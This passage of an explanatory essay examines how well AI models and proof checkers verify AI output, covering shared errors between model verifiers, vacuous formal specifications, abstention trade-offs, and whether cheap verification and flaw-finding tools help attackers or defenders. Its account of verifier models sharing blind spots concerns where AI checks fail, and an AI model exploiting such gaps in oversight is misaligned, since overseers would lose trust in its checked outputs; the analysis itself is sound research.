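Shared errors make a second model less effective as a check, whatever their cause. Suppose the second model answers each question itself and accepts the first model's answer if the two match. Suppose also that it gets half of the first model's failed questions wrong. If both models choose at random among three wrong options, the second model accepts 17% of the first model's wrong answers. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, it accepts 30%.

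In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models and found that checking helped most when the verifier came from a different model family, and least when a model checked its own answers. Stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they or a closely related model had written it. Some models had little to gain from a separate check because they already checked their work as they answered, as Qwen3 models did in 96% of their outputs. Checking was most useful for mathematics and logic.

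Choosing a verifier from another model family doesn't remove the overlap in errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with ideal cut-offs. Doing so mainly saved money, since the language models cost at least 16 times as much as Jev.

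That study used human opinion as its standard for things such as essay quality, on which people often disagree. Some of the shared "errors" may just be stricter marking. Kim and colleagues provide more direct evidence for questions with a definite answer.

### Machine-checked proof

Formal verification starts with a program and a precise statement of what it must do, called a specification. A person or a model writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small piece of software called a proof checker checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing such proofs suits language models very well because hallucinations do no harm, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again.

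Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. Such proofs used to take experts years, but Claude's took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

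The project built on fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs, while the new proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes. They show that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. But they apply only to 239 specific ways of running the libraries' code, on a simplified model of Linux and one type of chip. EconoTimes points out that the libraries may still have other bugs. For example, they could give wrong answers without crashing.

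The proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, so the errors that matter are in the specification. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A program that always returns zero would meet this specification, even though the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can be called "verified" when little has been proved about it. The team rebuilt an existing system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On a set of simple coding tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of these, 94.7% included no formal guarantee about their results, and only 1.9% included one that referred to the separate specification. Dafny had mostly confirmed more basic properties, such as that the programs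 would eventually stop. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report the acceptance rate, since the system was never instructed to include such guarantees.

Their own system does require a link to the specification, yet 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests. In mathematics, Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into formal statements before proving them. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

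Even a good specification covers only part of what runs on a computer. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program with a machine-checked proof. The runs turned up no memory errors in the program's own code, but they did turn up two bugs, both in parts that the proof didn't cover.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. Their company sells help with this, but the results of Vempaty and colleagues suggest the same.

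### Declining to answer

A system can decline to answer when it is unsure, which makes the answers it does give more reliable but leaves some questions unanswered. On Artificial Analysis' factual test, Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of questions right and 12% wrong and mostly declined the rest, so about 87% of its definite answers were right. If it had guessed at the remaining questions and got them all wrong, that figure would have been 79%.

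The error rates that Gupta and Joshi report for the two mathematics verifiers show how steep the trade-off can be. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and the system withholds every answer its verifier rejects.

| Verifier | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Lenient (accepts 33.6% of wrong answers, rejects 16.2% of right ones) | 587 | 101 | 85% |
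| Strict (accepts 2.0% of wrong answers, rejects 39.2% of right ones) | 426 | 6 | 99% |

The strict verifier withholds 161 more right answers than the lenient one and stops 95 more wrong ones. Using it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 1.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. The two rates come from different tests, and the strict verifier's test used artificially altered wrong answers, which may have been easier to spot.

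Declining to answer doesn't prevent errors when the model and the verifier are both confident in a wrong answer. It can also create more work for people. If an expert has to handle every question the system declines, the strict verifier sends the expert 568 of the 1,000 questions.

### Who gains from a cheaper check

A verifier that works on many kinds of question lowers the cost of finding a right answer for everyone, including people who misuse the model. In the earlier example of a model that is right 2% of the time, cutting the cost of each check from $1,000 to $10 makes finding and confirming a right answer about 100 times cheaper.

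Easier checking would make little difference to most fraud, where the sender doesn't need to check, or to the first stage of a computer intrusion, where the target's response already shows what worked. People who lack the expertise to spot errors, such as the novices in the biology trials, would gain the most. In the earlier example of a plan with four critical errors, a novice who catches 20% of errors has a 0.2% chance of catching all four. If a model verifier catches half of the errors that the novice misses, the chance rises to 13%.

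That calculation overstates how much the verifier helps, because a second model tends to miss the same errors as the first. The novice would still have to fix the plan and carry it out. The same verifier would help an honest student just as much, but its developer has no easy way to give it only to the student.

A proof that a program is safe helps the people who run it much more than it helps attackers, who learn from it only which kinds of attack will fail. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors, which proofs can rule out. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that cheap proofs could free defenders from racing to fix one flaw after another. Galois has a commercial interest in formal verification, and its argument holds only for properties that somebody has specified and proved.

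The search for a proof can help attackers as well as defenders, because it also turns up bugs. Tolmach and Klaus describe how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write a formal version of some of the company's software, which led to 16 sets of fixes. An attacker could do the same with somebody else's open-source program and keep the bugs secret.

Checking is often the bottleneck for defenders. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Claude Mythos Preview produced 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 90.8% to be real, but only 97 fixes had reached the projects. An attacker with the same list could stop at the first flaw that worked, while defenders have to go through all of it. An accurate verifier that takes little effort to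 use would therefore save defenders far more work than it would save attackers.

The 90.8% figure may not apply to the rest of the list if the firms started with the most promising cases. That figure also depends on who decides what counts as a vulnerability. For example, curl's maintainers reclassified most of the findings from Anthropic's later scan.

### Restricting access to checking tools

The main argument for restricting a tool that finds and confirms software flaws is that the restriction gives defenders a head start. Anthropic's Project Glasswing limited Claude Mythos to security researchers, according to the programmer Willison's blog. Anthropic also tells maintainers privately about each confirmed flaw and gives them time to fix it before publishing the details (Anthropic, 2026). The head start helps most if maintainers can use it, but there were 97 fixes for more than 1,700 confirmed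 flaws, which suggests that many couldn't keep up.

Restricting one company's tool also doesn't stop others from building similar ones. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes an open-source tool that uses language models to look for flaws and then tests whether they are real. Attackers can use it, but so can a volunteer who maintains a small project and would never get into a restricted programme.

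The case for restriction is stronger in biology, where the difficulty of checking seems to be part of what holds novices back. A verifier that reliably found the mistakes in a dangerous plan would remove some of that difficulty, and biology has no equivalent of a software update to protect everybody afterwards.

Restrictions also make some safety research harder. The Active Site trial could measure how much models help novices only because its participants used models without the usual filters. Outsiders also need access to a model to find out how often it is wrong as a verifier. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring this separately for each pair of models, using questions with known answers.

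Screening people for access is also a check that can go wrong. Suppose 10,000 legitimate researchers and ten misusers apply to use a tool, and the screening wrongly refuses 5% of the researchers but stops 90% of the misusers. It turns away 500 researchers to stop nine misusers. That could easily be worth it for a tool that corrects plans for making a pathogen, but it would make no sense for one that checks citations or proofs. Anthropic has published some of its proofs and invited others to verify them, which makes the proofs more trustworthy and helps attackers very little.
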